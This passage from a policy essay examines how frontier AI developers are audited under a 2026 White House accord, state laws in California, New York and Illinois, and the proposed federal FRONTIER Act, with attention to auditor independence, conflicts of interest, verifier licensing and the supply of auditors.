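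A company that misses a date faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That difficulty would be a reason to give auditors more access and time, but the accord does not guarantee either.

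A cheap benchmark run could therefore pass for compliance. For example, a company could have its controls assessed by the consultants who designed them. The consultants could spend an afternoon running Petri's default scenarios, find nothing serious and report to the board that the controls work. Nobody has the job of rejecting that report, even though testing the model reveals little about whether staff would notice a misbehaving agent on the company's own computers, which is what many of the controls are for.

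### What auditing firms want from the accord

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts, an independent check on the assessors' work, and accreditation where appropriate.

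Desai runs Schellman, and her article discloses that the firm sells the kind of accredited assurance she writes about. If companies could hire only accredited auditors, Schellman would gain customers and lose some of its cheaper competitors.

Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects auditors who work properly from being "undercut by those who don't". Akerlof made the same argument about sellers of good used cars. The auditor claims to be one of those who work properly, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

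The criticism is right, even though the critics stand to gain from it. Their interest is a better reason to be careful about the remedy than to dismiss the criticism. Accreditation favours established firms, while back-checks like Gujarat's are fairer to newcomers. Desai's call for independent quality checks could include back-checks. She also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers to take part.

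### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, which must set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. A company that reported no outside involvement would apparently comply, so even a benchmark run by an outsider would exceed the law's requirements.

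New York's RAISE Act originally required audits, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. The amended act follows the same template as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois adopted this template and added an audit requirement.

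Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must then hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework.

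An auditor in Illinois thus checks whether a company kept promises that it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises to run an automated bioweapons benchmark before each release and to delay the release if the model scores above 80%. The auditor finds a log with a score of 74% and reports that the company complied. The benchmark's grader may be broken, but the audit does not cover that. Another company promises six months of testing by biologists and stops after five. It gets a worse audit result than the first company, although it tested its model far more thoroughly.

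This gives companies a reason to promise less. That incentive would be weaker if customers and journalists compared the frameworks, which the law requires companies to publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulation should focus on such published frameworks. If lawmakers follow it, more laws will have this weakness unless they also require an assessment of each framework's quality.

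Illinois officials may not see much more of the audit than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the company must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Officials could have only a redacted version to rely on, like readers of METR's November assessment.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a level 2 audit costs at least as much as the first fine, so a company could skip one without losing money. The risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

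### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is meant to answer the question that Illinois leaves out. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. As introduced, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up two kinds of outside assessment.

One is a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on her findings. She has to describe her methods and conflicts of interest, name the people who worked on the audit and sign the result. These rules would exclude the consultants' afternoon of testing with Petri, if someone read the report. But a short audit could still be enough if the framework contained few commitments.

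The other applies only to the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each must hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier judges whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and reports at least every six months.

The bill deals with several problems that came up in METR's work with Anthropic:

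- The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't cut anything before officials see it.
- Officials can read the unredacted report and its supporting material.
- If an official thinks the company has removed too much from the public version, the department must review the cuts within 30 days.
- The verifier has to describe any limits on its access.

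The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like Gujarat's back-checks. But the largest developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. A verifier might therefore be lenient to keep its client, unless it feared its licensor more than losing the contract.

A verifier can't decide whether a model's safeguards are acceptable from a benchmark score alone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year and might cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $2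 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

If a verifier concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model. Under the accord, by contrast, a bad finding is reported no further than the company's board.

Verifiers would take on little legal risk. The July text protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. There is a good argument for this protection. Without it, one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster would bankrupt METR or any similar group, and few specialists would take the job. But the threat of a lawsuit is also one of the few hard-to-fake signals of careful work. A merely careless verifier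 could lose only its licence, so the rules for granting and revoking licences would have to be strict.

An earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), published in June, set out how licensing might work. Applicants would have had to submit the benchmarks and methods they planned to use. The government would have licensed them only if it found every part of the plan adequate, and would have had to revoke the licence if new technology made their methods obsolete. This would have been the most direct defence against unvalidated tests in any of these rules, but it depended on officials being able to recognise a valid benchmark, which the researchers who build benchmarks often can't do. The July text leaves the details of licensing to regulations.

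The industry group NetChoice objected to the June draft. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the group's policy director calls the auditing "aggressive" and warns that it could expose trade secrets. Both the June draft and the July text let companies impose security rules on auditors, and the July text lets them require auditors to read documents on the premises and take no copies. These rules address most of the objection but slow the auditors' work.

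A larger dispute was about the states. The July text would have stopped them from imposing new auditing duties, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among its targets. That law, the first in any state to require audits of frontier AI developers, could have lost the requirement before anyone carried out an audit. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would no longer override stronger state laws.

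### Whether enough auditors exist

All these rules depend on companies being able to find somebody to hire, and several of them allow for a shortage. The EU code excuses a company that can't find an evaluator. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers don't need a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one that can take on a client, so licensing a single small firm could begin that year for all of them. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

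Outside testing does not require many people. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each model needs an outside evaluation for each of the four risks that the EU code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If each of these 80 evaluations takes three people four weeks, the work adds up to 4,800 working days a year, or about 22 full-time jobs.

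But the work won't arrive evenly. If all five companies released a model in the same month, they would need 60 people at once. Someone who can judge a bioweapons test usually can't judge a hacking test, so the 60 would have to include 15 specialists in each risk. Many of the people with these skills work for the companies or have close ties to them.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of licensed verifiers, says that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, expects a competitive market of verifiers to solve the problem. Competition would bring in more people, but it could also reward lenient verifiers as long as companies choose their own.

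The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier companies. Companies would no longer choose their examiners, but good tests would still be scarce, as AISI's experience with its hacking range showed.

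The shortage is less serious for audits like those in Illinois. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures resembles the work that firms such as Schellman and KPMG already do on data security, and they can hire technical experts for the rest. They also have until 2028 to prepare. One audit could serve both the Illinois law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, because under each the auditor determines whether a company substantially complied with its framework. An evaluation under the EU code couldn't replace that audit, because the evaluators test the model and leave the company's conduct for others to assess.
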